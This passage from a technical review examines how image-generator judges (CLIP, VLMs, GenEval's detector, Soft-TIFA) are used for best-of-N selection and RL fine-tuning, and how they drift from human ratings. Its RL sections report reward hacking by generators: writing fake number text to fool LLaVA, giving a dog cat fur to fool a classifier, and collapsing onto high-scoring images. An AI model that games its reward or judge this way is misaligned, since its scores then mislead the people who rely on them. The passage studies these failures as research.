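Selection came close to fine-tuning on prompts that test only colour binding, and the differences could be due to chance. It was far behind on prompts that test positions. It was ahead on prompts like "three books and four bottles", perhaps because each RL training prompt specified a count for only one kind of object. The second check found the same pattern, and the gap between the two methods changed by less than six points for every kind of prompt.

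### Wrong images that convince a second judge

The human labels also show which errors the held-out judges missed. People rejected 118 selected images and 96 fine-tuned ones in the first check, and 115 and 89 in the second. The table gives the percentage of these wrong images that each judge passed:

| Held-out judge | Selected, first check | Fine-tuned, first check | Selected, second check | Fine-tuned, second check |
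| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7 | 18.8 | 40.9 | 6.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2 | 17.7 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1 | 14.6 | 35.7 | 7.9 |
| Detector judge | 13.6 | 9.4 | 16.5 | 6.7 |

All three multimodal judges passed about a third or more of the wrong selected images, but a much smaller share of the wrong images from fine-tuning. Bhatnagar's explanation is that InternVL3.5 picked each selected image over 15 others, so the wrong ones tend to have errors that a multimodal model misses.

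The judges might also have made the same mistakes because InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL both use a Qwen3 language model. To test this, Bhatnagar added Idefics3-8B, which comes from another group and uses a Llama language model. It passed wrong selected images almost as often, so the shared language model can't be the main cause. A Qwen judge four times as large didn't solve the problem either. These extra judges were added to the study later, and their samples are small. For Idefics3, the gap between selected and fine-tuned images was 14.5 points in the first check (95% interval 3.2 to 25.6) and 25.5 points in the second (95% interval 16.0 to 35.1).

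About 14% of the selected images that Idefics3 passed were wrong in each check, compared with about 6% in the first check and 3% in the second for the fine-tuned generator. A developer who used Idefics3 to compare the two methods would therefore underestimate the fine-tuned generator's advantage. Its lead was 3.8 points in the first check and 0.8 in the second by Idefics3's scoring, but 5.5 and 6.5 by people's.

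However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two sets of wrong images come from different mixes of prompts. In the first check, 40 of the 118 wrong selected images were for prompts that specify a position, compared with 11 of the 96 wrong fine-tuned images. If multimodal judges miss wrong positions more often than wrong counts, they would pass more of the selected images even if selection had no effect. Qwen3-VL does seem to miss wrong positions. On position prompts in the first check, the fine-tuned generator led by 36.7 points when people judged the images, but by only 6.3 points when Qwen3-VL did.

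A cleaner comparison would use wrong base images chosen at random for the same prompts. The study comes close for 80 of the prompts, where one person also labelled randomly chosen base images. Among images that passed both of the original held-out judges, 97% of the random ones and 98% of the selected ones were correct. So selection had not made a pass less trustworthy under this stricter rule, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. The result also doesn't show how the multimodal judges would have done alone.

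### The detector's opposite error

The detector judge passed fewer wrong images but rejected many correct ones. In the first check, it passed 89.7% of the correct fine-tuned images but only 78.9% of the correct selected ones. As a result, it gave the fine-tuned generator a lead of 10.8 points, about twice the lead that people found.

Most of this unevenness comes from colours. On prompts that mention a colour, the detector judge passed 81.8% of the correct fine-tuned images and 60.7% of the correct selected ones. Its colour check uses the same CLIP classifier as the GenEval reward, so RL may have taught the generator to produce colours that this classifier recognizes easily. When Bhatnagar replaced the classifier with SigLIP, the gap on these prompts stayed at 20.6 points in the first check and shrank to 12.6 in the second, so the choice of classifier explains only part of the gap. Naming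 the colour of each detected object may favour the fine-tuned images whichever model is used.

A held-out judge can therefore distort a comparison in either direction. If it resembles the judge used for selection, it tends to miss the errors that survived selection. If it resembles the training reward, it tends to favour the generator trained on that reward. On the same images, one judge made the two methods look equal and the other doubled the difference between them.

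### Batches without a correct image

Selection can return a wrong image because the judge overlooked a correct candidate or because there was none to find. To separate these cases, Bhatnagar had people look through up to eight base images per prompt until they found a correct one. The table compares what they found with single base images and with InternVL3.5's choice from 16:

| | Prompts without a position (319) | Prompts with a position (79) |
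| --- | --- | --- |
| One base image is correct | 65.8% | 26.6% |
| InternVL3.5's choice from 16 is correct | about 76% | about 50% |
| A person finds a correct image among 8 | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| One fine-tuned image is correct | 75.9% | 92.4% |

When the prompt didn't specify a position, the base generator usually made a correct image, but the judge sometimes missed it. A person choosing from eight images succeeded on about ten more prompts in every hundred than InternVL3.5 did choosing from 16, so a better judge could improve selection without changing the generator. The human success rate may be slightly too high, because a labeller who sometimes accepts a wrong image has up to eight chances to do so on each prompt.

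On position prompts, though, selection nearly doubled the share of correct images, so the judge, InternVL3.5, could evidently recognize many correct layouts. But for 38 of these 79 prompts, people found no correct image among the eight. The judge can only choose a wrong image in those cases, so selection can increase the share of false passes even if the judge doesn't rank wrong images above correct ones.

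For colour binding, it is harder to tell how many correct images InternVL3.5 overlooked, because the detector judge is too harsh about colours. In the first check, the two original held-out judges together passed 28% of the selected images for prompts with three coloured objects, while people accepted 72%. The judges' figures for these prompts are therefore too low. By their count, a single unselected image was correct for 15.1% of the prompts, the image InternVL3.5 chose from 16 base images was correct for 24.7%, and the 16 included a correct image for 66.1%. These figures support some gain from selection, but they can't show whether InternVL3.5 is a weak judge of binding or how much better a perfect judge would do.

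With 16 candidates, the choice of selecting judge matters more than adding further candidates. An image counts as correct here if both original held-out judges pass it. A single image was correct for 41.2% of all prompts. Selecting from 16 candidates with CLIPScore or PickScore raised this only slightly, to 47.2% and 46.5% respectively, while InternVL3.5 raised it to 58.8%. Doubling the number of candidates to 32 brought InternVL3.5 only to 60.3%. The one exception to this rise was on the 140 prompts with objects outside COCO, where accuracy peaked at 20 candidates and was 0.6 points lower at 32.

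A larger judge may select better images. In the second check, people accepted 75.4% of the images selected by the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5, compared with 71.1% of those selected by the smaller version. Part of this gain may be luck, because the difference under the automatic rule was less than one point when Bhatnagar averaged over all possible batches of 16.

Using the same judge to guide a search helped little. The search, much like the zero-order search of Ma and colleagues, tried noise near that of the best image so far. With the same compute as best-of-16, it was correct for 60.6% of prompts, 1.8 points more than plain selection, a difference that could be due to chance.

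Whether selection improves binding depends first on whether the candidates include a correct image. For "a white globe and a pink watermelon", the base generator produced no correct image in its first 128 attempts, but people confirmed one among 1,024. For "a green laptop left of a pink pizza", Bhatnagar found none among 1,024, although the fine-tuned generator could draw it. On a prompt like that, each additional candidate mostly adds another chance that the judge will score a wrong image highly.

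## Fine-tuning generators on a judge's score

Selection can't help with a prompt that the generator almost never gets right, but fine-tuning can make rare correct images common. It can do the same for anything else the judge scores highly.

### Following the gradient back into the generator

A program can continue the calculation of a judge's gradient backwards, from the image through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call their version DRaFT. Each round works like this:

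1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise.
2. Run all the sampling steps (50 in their experiments) to make a finished image.
3. Score the image with the judge.
4. Work out how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the score.
5. Change the weights slightly in the direction that raises it.

To save memory, they freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. They found that step 4 works better when the gradient goes back through only the last sampling step, because gradients that pass through many steps can become enormous. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Human Preference Score v2 raised its average score from 0.270 to 0.347 when the gradient went back one step, but only to 0.303 when it went back through all 50.

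Xu and colleagues introduced an earlier method of this kind, ReFL, together with ImageReward. ReFL stops sampling at a random step near the end, estimates the finished image from the partly denoised one, and scores the estimate. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, ReFL reached 0.343. Clark and colleagues' fastest variant, which adds fresh noise to the finished image and learns from several denoised copies, reached 0.354.

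These methods raise scores so efficiently that side effects appear quickly. When Clark and colleagues trained a generator to raise its score from a predictor of visual appeal, using the names of 45 animals as prompts, the images first improved and then collapsed into nearly identical high-scoring pictures. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the predictor's units didn't prevent this. A bonus for varied images increased variety but lowered the appeal score. The collapse shows how far training can narrow a generator's output, but it isn't evidence about binding, because the predictor never receives the prompt.

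Fine-tuning on judges that receive the prompt had mixed results. After training on a weighted mix of PickScore, Human Preference Score v2 and the appeal predictor, the generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, up from less than half the time. But it made elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When CLIP similarity was the only reward, the score for the raccoon prompt rose, but picture quality eventually got worse.

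Two further experiments show how literally a generator can fit its reward. In one, the prompt was "a bowl of fruit" and the reward added up an object detector's scores for strawberries. The bowls filled with more strawberries as training went on. Clark and colleagues wanted this result, but the same reward would be a poor choice for "three strawberries" because it keeps rising with each extra strawberry. In the other experiment, the prompt named an animal such as a dog, and the reward was based on a classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The generator kept the dog's shape but gave it cat-like fur, which was enough to get a high cat score from the classifier.

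### Denoising as a series of decisions

Some judges, including GenEval's detector rules, provide no gradient. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which can work with such judges because it uses only their scores. DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision about what the next, slightly less noisy image should be, based on the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image.

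The sampler adds a little randomness at every step. The network's prediction sets the centre of a bell curve, and the sampler draws the next image from that curve. A program can therefore calculate exactly how likely the generator was to take each step. The reward comes only at the end, when the judge scores the finished image, and the update is

change in weights ∝ r(image, prompt) × Σ ∇ log p(next image | current image, prompt),

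where the sum runs over the steps. The term ∇ log p is the direction in which to change the weights to make that step more likely. Black and colleagues subtract the average score for the prompt from r and divide by the standard deviation. As a result, the steps that led to an above-average image become more likely, and those that led to a below-average image become less likely. Ignoring the judge's gradient makes learning slow. Clark and colleagues report that their method maximized the appeal score over 200 times faster than DDPO.

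One set of experiments used LLaVA, a question-answering model, as the judge. LLaVA answered the question "what is happening in this image?" for each image, and the reward was the similarity between its answer and the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. After training, the images matched their prompts much better. They also looked more like cartoons, perhaps because pictures of animals doing these things are usually cartoons, or because LLaVA recognises simple pictures more easily. Before training, the generator had never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues point out that it could improve on these only by applying what it had learned from other prompts.

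On prompts of the form "n animals", the generator wrote text loosely resembling the requested number instead of drawing that many animals, and LLaVA took the writing as evidence of the number. In one example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above a picture of eight turtles. This is a typographic attack, like the writing in CLIPDraw's drawings, but here the judge was a question-answering model and the generator had no gradient from it to follow. Black and colleagues show only this example and don't report how often this happened. For the sample pictures from their other experiments, they chose by hand the last version of each generator before it began to deteriorate.

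### Four prompts, one at a time

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their version adds a penalty for moving away from the original generator, so that training minimizes

−α · reward + β · KL(new generator, original generator),

with the KL added up over the denoising steps. The judge was ImageReward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on each of four prompts:

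- "A green colored rabbit" (colour)
- "Four wolves in the park" (count)
- "A cat and a dog" (composition)
- "A dog on the moon" (location)

Training with DPOK corrected images that had too few wolves, an astronaut in place of a dog, or a green background in place of a green rabbit. The last correction shows that training on a judge's score can reduce colour leakage. Eight people compared DPOK's images with those from a simpler method, which trains on a fixed set of 20,000 images weighted by their scores, and preferred DPOK's for both quality and match with the prompt.

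None of the four prompts gives different colours to two objects, so this experiment couldn't reveal swapped colours. Training on a single prompt is also weak evidence of general ability, although Fan and colleagues saw improvements on several related prompts. For larger runs with 104 and 183 prompts, they report ImageReward's own score and the appeal score, neither of which isolates binding.

Black and colleagues trained one generator on all four prompts without the KL penalty. Within 25,000 scored images, the appeal score for the wolves began to fall, which they interpret as the start of overoptimization. The appeal score can show that pictures are getting uglier, but not that they contain the wrong number of wolves.

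### Scores compared within a group

Many newer methods use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which researchers first developed for language models. The program generates a group of images for the same prompt and converts each score r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

The update then uses the advantage in place of the reward. Limiting how far each update can change the probabilities keeps training stable, and many versions add a KL penalty.

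Only differences within the group matter, so it's harmless if a judge gives generally low scores to one prompt and high scores to another. But dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones. Suppose a judge ignores binding and gives slightly higher scores to sharper pictures of a red cube beside a blue sphere:

| Image | Score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
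| Correct colours, blurred | 0.280 | −1.34 |
| Swapped colours, slightly blurred | 0.282 | −0.45 |
| Correct colours, fairly sharp | 0.284 | +0.45 |
| Swapped colours, sharp | 0.286 | +1.34 |

The advantages would be the same if the scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In this group, training pushes hardest towards a swapped image. Over many groups, such pushes cancel out unless the generator's swapped images tend to be sharper.

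### Better binding from a judge that is poor at it

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, obtained large gains using CLIP as the reward, although its weakness with swapped colours makes it seem a bad choice for compositional prompts. Their method, Mask-GRPO, applies GRPO to Show-o, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters that starts from a grid of blank tokens. At each step, Show-o predicts every blank token, keeps the most confident predictions and blanks the rest again. Counting all the predictions when calculating a step's probability worked poorly, so Luo and colleagues based it mainly on the tokens that Show-o keeps.

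The training prompts were web captions, with none in GenEval's style. GenEval's pass rates before and after training were:

| GenEval task | Show-o | After training on CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One object | 95% | 99% |
| Two objects | 52% | 90% |
| Counting | 49% | 69% |
| Colour of one object | 82% | 85% |
| Position | 11% | 35% |
| Two objects in different colours | 28% | 59% |
| Average | 53% | 73% |

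Luo and colleagues explain this by pointing out that GRPO never uses the absolute score. They argue that CLIP's scores are good enough if they tend to be higher for the more correct images in a group, even if they don't show whether any one image is correct.

They tested this idea with ten counting prompts, such as "a photo of six clocks". They generated correct images and had CLIP score each one with the right number in the caption, with half that number and with twice that number. The right number scored highest for all ten prompts. The average was 36.2, compared with 31.0 for half and 31.7 for double. (The paper's summary line gives 35.19 for the right number, but the ten values listed above it average 36.15.)

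This check compares captions for a fixed image, while GRPO compares images for a fixed caption. The difference matters because CLIP did much worse on Winoground when choosing images than when choosing captions. A closer test would have scored pictures of three, six and twelve clocks against the caption "six clocks". The check also leaves out counts that are off by one, such as five clocks instead of six, which an image generator could easily produce. It has no prompts with exchanged attributes, although Luo and colleagues use the same explanation for the gain in binding.

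Much of that gain may come simply from both objects appearing more often. A prompt for two objects in different colours can't pass unless both appear, and CLIP is good at detecting a missing object. Show-o's pass rate on two-object prompts rose from 52% to 90%. Even if it coloured the objects correctly no more often than before when both were present, its score on two-colour prompts would have risen from 28% to about 48% (28% × 90/52), which is about two thirds of the actual improvement. This estimate is rough because the two tasks use different prompts. The remaining third could come from better binding or from fewer images missing one of the colours. GenEval also uses CLIP to identify colours, so the test isn't entirely independent of the reward.

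Training on CLIP can therefore raise a binding score even if CLIP can't detect swaps, much as picking images by CLIPScore did. We expect this gain to stop once the generator reliably draws both objects and both colours.

Luo and colleagues also found that training often stalled when the scores in a group were very close together, so they discarded such groups and generated new ones. Without this filter, the GenEval average reached only 60%.

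### Training on preferences, detections and answers

Hong and colleagues compared several rewards on the same generator, a one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. One run used Human Preference Score, another the object detector Grounding DINO, and a third ORM, a multimodal model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth combined Human Preference Score with Grounding DINO. They tracked scores from eight judges during training.

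Each run mainly raised the kind of score it was trained on. Training on Human Preference Score raised that score and the appeal score but lowered the scores from Grounding DINO and ORM, which check images for the content of the prompt. That run's metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered the preference and appeal scores. VQAScore, which no run used as a reward, did not rise consistently in any of them.

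The fall in content scores during training on Human Preference Score is the closest these experiments come to showing that optimization makes binding worse. But those scores don't separate swapped colours from missing objects, and a detector may do worse on oversaturated pictures. Consistency with the prompt improved, however, on WISE, a benchmark that also rates realism and appeal. It rose from 0.242 to 0.296 with training on Human Preference Score, and to 0.321 with training on ORM.

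Human Preference Score also led to vivid, oversaturated images, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. With every reward, some images had distorted or duplicated structures, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs, and a human body with a bear's head.

The pairs of clean and distorted images on which Hong and colleagues tested judges suggest why training didn't remove these faults. These are the counts for four of the judges, out of 202 pairs:

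| Judge | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Preference Score | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

Human Preference Score scored the flawed image higher nearly half the time. Grounding DINO and ORM tied on more than 70% of pairs, and a tie doesn't push training toward the clean image. But all three gave the clean image the higher score more often than the flawed one, so on these pairs the flaws alone didn't raise the score. They may have been side effects of other changes that did.

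These faults are not strictly misbinding. A bent racket can have the right colour, and a second copy of an object makes the count wrong without moving any property to the wrong object. The bear's head on a human body is closer to misbinding, but Hong and colleagues present it as a distortion and don't measure how often colours or other attributes were swapped between objects.

### Training on GenEval's rules

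CLIP and Human Preference Score each give one number for the whole image. Flow-GRPO instead uses GenEval's separate checks as its reward. It raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, from 0.63 to 0.95.

Flow models normally sample without added randomness, so their steps have no probabilities for training to adjust. Flow-GRPO therefore adds random noise at each step during training, in a way that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. It then compares 24 images per prompt. Each image gets separate scores for the number of each object, its colour and its position relative to another object, and the reward is their average. If the detector and the colour check work, an image of two objects with their colours swapped scores for the objects but not for the colours, so its reward is clearly lower than a correct image's.

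Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, examined what the generator had learned. For each of GenEval's 553 prompts, they made 32 images with the original generator and 32 with the trained one, using the same starting noise for both. None of these prompts was among the 33,199 used in training.

They first looked at surplus objects. GenEval's official rule, as they describe it, accepts an image with at least the requested number of each object, so a picture with two red cups and a blue bowl can pass for "a photo of a red cup and a blue bowl". Their strict rule requires the exact number. The choice of rule changes the original generator's result much more than the trained one's:

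| | Original generator | After Flow-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official rule | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Strict rule | 0.51 | 0.91 |

About 13% of the original generator's images passed only because the official rule allows extra objects. After training, that fell to about 3%. The training reward gives full marks only when the number of objects is exactly right, so this generator learned to draw fewer extras. We would expect a generator trained on a reward like the one for strawberries to draw more of them.

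### New abilities or more reliable ones

Training could have taught the generator to make images it couldn't make before, or it could have made occasional successes more frequent. To tell these apart, Zhang and Liu calculated how often at least one of the 32 images was correct, as well as how often a single image was. They also calculated how many images from the original generator it takes to match one from the trained generator, assuming that someone picks out a correct image whenever there is one. These are the results under the strict rule:

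| Task | Original, one image | Original, at least one of 32 | Trained, one image | Original images needed to match one trained image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 8 |
| Colour of one object | 71% | 96% | 89% | 5 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | more than 128 |
| Two objects in different colours | 37% | 90% | 79% | 8 |

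For the first four tasks, the original generator could already make a correct image for nearly every prompt. Training mostly made correct images more frequent, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening.

The results for position were different. The original generator failed in all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 position prompts, but the trained generator succeeded on those 31 prompts 93% of the time, which Zhang and Liu call unlocking. Failing 32 times doesn't prove that a prompt was impossible for the original generator, since its true success rate could still be as high as 9%. But further tests suggest that training did more than amplify rare successes. When the original generator drew both objects for one of these 31 prompts, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training. The trained generator's success on a position prompt also hardly depended on how often the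 original had succeeded, whereas on the other tasks, prompts that were hard before training usually remained harder afterwards.

The generator can't learn an arrangement from a group of images if none of them shows it. If 1% of images for a prompt are correct, 79% of groups of 24 contain no correct image (0.99^24). Zhang and Liu suggest that the generator learned from other prompts instead. If words like "left of" generally have little effect on its images, successes on some prompts can correct that for all prompts, as may have happened with DDPO's dolphin on a bike.

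Attribute binding falls in between. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct images from 37% to 79%, which a perfect judge could also have achieved by picking the best of eight images from the original generator. For ten prompts, none of the original 32 images was correct. The fine-tuned generator solved nine of these at least once, but its average success rate across the ten was only 24%. The prompt it never solved was "a black kite and a green bear", where it drew the kite as a bird of prey, an error in word meaning rather than a swap of colours.

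Zhang and Liu also trained the generator themselves, holding out 20 kinds of object for testing. After 14,000 images, correct binding on the held-out objects had risen from 30% to 42%, while correct positions were still at 18%. Position prompts that had never succeeded began to work only after 44,000 to 78,000 training images for relations, and they worked first for objects that appeared in training.

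These comparisons used GenEval's rules both to train the generators and to evaluate them, so the results could partly reflect a generator that has learned to score well with the detector without matching the prompt better. Bhatnagar's human checks of a generator trained on GenEval's score make it unlikely that this effect explains most of the gain in binding.

### A purple bear

On one colour prompt, training fits the generator to the detector more closely than to the prompt. For "a purple bear", the original generator draws a purple toy. GenEval's detector classifies the toy as a teddy bear, a separate category in its list, so the image fails. When Zhang and Liu counted teddy bears as correct, all the sampled images passed. The original generator had already bound the colour to the object correctly, and GenEval was marking a reasonable reading of the prompt as wrong.

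Flow-GRPO's usual version, which includes a KL penalty, kept drawing the toy. A version trained without the penalty switched to the kind of bear the detector accepts, always in the same pale style. It also succeeded at least once on each of the four single-colour prompts that the original generator had never solved, with an average success rate of 73%. The usual version succeeded on only one of the four, and its average was 16%. But for two objects in different colours, 80% of images were correct without the penalty and 79% with it.

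A higher score can therefore mean that the generator now draws a word in the narrower sense that the judge rewards. In this case the new picture also fits the prompt, so only variety is lost. If the judge rewarded a wrong sense, the same fine-tuning would produce pictures that score well but don't fit the prompt.

### How well each exploit is documented

The ways in which these generators raised their scores fall into a few types, and the evidence for them is uneven:

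| Type | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written text | "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles | One published picture, with a well-understood mechanism |
| Surplus or duplicated objects | More and more strawberries, extra limbs | Sample pictures from several rewards, without counts |
| Simplified scenes | Plain pictures centred on the requested objects | Sample pictures from training on Grounding DINO and ORM |
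| Exchanged attributes | No example in these papers | No direct measurement of whether training increases swaps |

The turtles are the clearest example of the judge wrongly passing a picture, because the picture visibly violates the prompt. It is not known how often reinforcement learning finds this shortcut.

Whether fine-tuning produces surplus objects depends on the design of the reward. A reward that adds up detections encourages them, while Flow-GRPO's reward for exact counts reduced them. The extra limbs are harder to explain as an exploit, because Hong and colleagues' judges mostly overlooked such flaws without preferring them. Simplified scenes may not violate the prompt. If the prompt asks only for a red cube and a blue sphere, a plain picture of them is correct, even if a person would have liked a more interesting background.

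The lack of examples with swapped attributes is what we would expect if most judges score correct and swapped images about equally, but it is weak evidence that swaps don't occur. DDPO's prompts and the four DPOK prompts don't contain two colours that could be swapped, and swaps could have contributed undetected to the falling content scores in Hong and colleagues' experiment. A direct test would train a generator on Human Preference Score with prompts such as "a blue banana beside a yellow cup", where swapping the colours gives a more familiar picture, and have people check each object's colour during training.

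## Judges that are weaker than the generators they supervise

Developers often keep using the same judge while image generators improve. GenEval, for example, still scores new images with a detector trained on COCO photographs.

### How far GenEval's scores drifted from people's

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) use "benchmark drift" to mean the growing mismatch between an unchanged judge and human opinion. To measure it, they ran GenEval's 553 prompts through eight generators released from 2022 onwards. They also ran more detailed versions of the prompts through the six whose training had included such rewriting. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, giving 23,226 annotations, and the majority verdict counted. The annotators answered a separate question about whether the objects were well formed, so that they wouldn't mark an image as wrong just because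 it was ugly.

The table gives the percentage of images from the original prompts that GenEval passed and the percentage that people found correct. The last column is calculated as explained below.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Judge with fixed error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67.6 |
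| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 68.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 80.2 |

The largest gap is 17.7 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The leads reported for new generators on GenEval are often only two or three points. With the rewritten prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of images correct for each of the last four generators in the table, so the benchmark has little room left to separate them. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) no longer uses GenEval as a main benchmark because of the gap between its scores and human preferences.

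Kamath and colleagues report the gap only for the whole benchmark, so we don't know which kinds of prompt drifted most, but they describe several causes of error. The detector mistook a dining table drawn by Bagel for a bench, perhaps because COCO's photographs usually show tables from above with chairs or people around them. It also mistook a toothbrush above a bus for a bird. The colour check is less reliable for objects with holes, because the background shows through. The position rule limits how far two boxes may overlap, so it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table. The colour and position problems could affect any generator's images, but the detector's mistakes are likely to increase as images look less like COCO's photographs.

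### Drift without a change in the judge

A growing gap doesn't have to mean that the judge makes more mistakes on each kind of image. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10% of correct images and rightly fails 90% of wrong ones. This is what happens to 100 images:

| | 30 images are correct | 95 images are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct images that fail | 3 | 9.5 |
| Wrong images that fail | 63 | 4.5 |
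| Share of failures that are mistaken | 5% | 68% |
| Score that the judge reports | 34% | 86% |

The judge has the same error rates on both generators, but it overrates the first by four points and underrates the second by nine. Many of the first generator's images are wrong, so the judge's mistaken approvals partly cancel out its mistaken rejections. The second generator's images are almost all correct, so nearly every mistake is a rejection, which lowers the score.

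The last column of the earlier table applies this to GenEval. It gives the scores generators would get from a judge that fails 15% of correct images and passes 15% of wrong ones, whichever generator made them. These scores are within five points of GenEval's for all eight generators. Such a judge would agree with people on 85% of images from each generator, close to the 83% in GenEval's original validation. This rough fit doesn't measure GenEval's error rates, but it shows that much of the drift could come simply from generators getting better.

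Fixed error rates can't explain why GenEval ranks the generators differently from people, though. GenEval scored Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini, while people scored Gemini 5.4 points above Bagel. GenEval passed 75.4% of Gemini's images when 93.1% were correct, so it must have failed at least 19% of the correct ones. This supports the view that its detector also has trouble with some newer images.

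### Rechecking the images that GenEval failed

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, provide a more direct look at GenEval's mistakes. EPIC is a search method that checks each part of a prompt separately, then edits the image or generates a new one if a check fails. After running it on GenEval's prompts, they had GPT-5.5 recheck the 227 final images that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them, or 83.7%, to be correct:

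| Prompts for | Images GenEval failed | Correct according to GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two objects in different colours | 90 | 75 |
| One object in a given colour | 41 | 29 |
| A number of objects | 41 | 35 |
| A position | 36 | 32 |
| One or two objects, nothing else | 19 | 19 |

The judge in the example above would produce about the same share of mistaken failures if 98% of images were correct.

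However, GPT-5.5 may itself be too lenient a judge. For "a white toilet and a red apple", GenEval had reported a pink apple, and GPT-5.5 accepted the image. But even if GPT-5.5 accepted every correct image and half of the wrong ones, about 153 of the 227 images (two thirds) would still be correct. The audit also covered only images that GenEval had failed, so it doesn't measure how many wrong images GenEval passed.

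Wrongly rejecting correct images matters less for best-of-N, where another correct image may still pass. In training, these errors push the generator away from correct images and towards the versions the judge recognises, as with the purple bear.

### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues replaced GenEval's prompts with 800 harder ones. Each has three to ten parts, where a part is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best in human ratings, getting 85.3% of parts right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. This is about what we would expect, since a prompt with seven parts, each right 85% of the time, would be entirely right only 32% of the time. Many of the attribute errors occurred when a prompt gave different attributes to different objects, so binding is still a problem for these generators.

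Their new judge, Soft-TIFA, uses fixed templates to write one question per part, such as "What color are the bicycles?" It then records the probability that a question-answering model gives to the right answer. For N parts with probabilities p1 to pN, it combines them in two ways:

- arithmetic mean = (p1 + p2 + … + pN) / N, which estimates the share of parts that are right
- geometric mean = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(1/N), which estimates whether the whole image is right

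Suppose the prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the image has the colours swapped. If the model gives 0.99 to each object question and 0.01 to each colour question, the arithmetic mean is 0.50 and the geometric mean is 0.10. Each colour question names its object, so the swap lowers the score.

The geometric mean is lenient towards images that get one part of a prompt wrong. If six parts of a seven-part prompt get a probability of 1 and the seventh gets 0.01, the image still scores 0.52. This helps explain why Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 44.6 on whole prompts, while people found only 31.0% of its images fully correct. The leniency matters when images have to pass a score threshold, but not in best-of-N for a single prompt, where the geometric mean ranks images in the same order as the plain product.

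To compare judges, Kamath and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct image outscored a randomly chosen wrong one. These are the results in percent, with the geometric mean for Soft-TIFA:

| Question-answering model | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 90.6 |

Within the Qwen family, asking about each part of an image separately helped the oldest model most. VQAScore's accuracy was high for generators released before the question-answering model and fell for later ones, while Soft-TIFA's fell less. Asking separate questions therefore seems to slow the loss of accuracy as newer generators appear. The human labels may favour Soft-TIFA somewhat, because annotators also judged each image part by part.

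Soft-TIFA still has a serious weakness with verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over". In images from FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, people judged these actions correct 65.0% of the time on average, but Soft-TIFA's average score for the same actions was 31.4.

### Whether checking is easier than generating

A generator has to get all parts of a prompt right in one image, but a judge can check them one at a time. This suggests that a judge could supervise a generator without being able to make the image itself.

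Suppose a judge answers each of seven questions correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and an image passes only if all seven answers are favourable. A correct image passes 70% of the time (0.95^7). An image with one wrong part passes only 3.7% of the time (0.05 × 0.95^6). If the generator gets 30% of its images right and the others each have one wrong part, 89% of the images that pass are correct. This judge rejects many correct images but passes few wrong ones, so it suits a search that can make more attempts.

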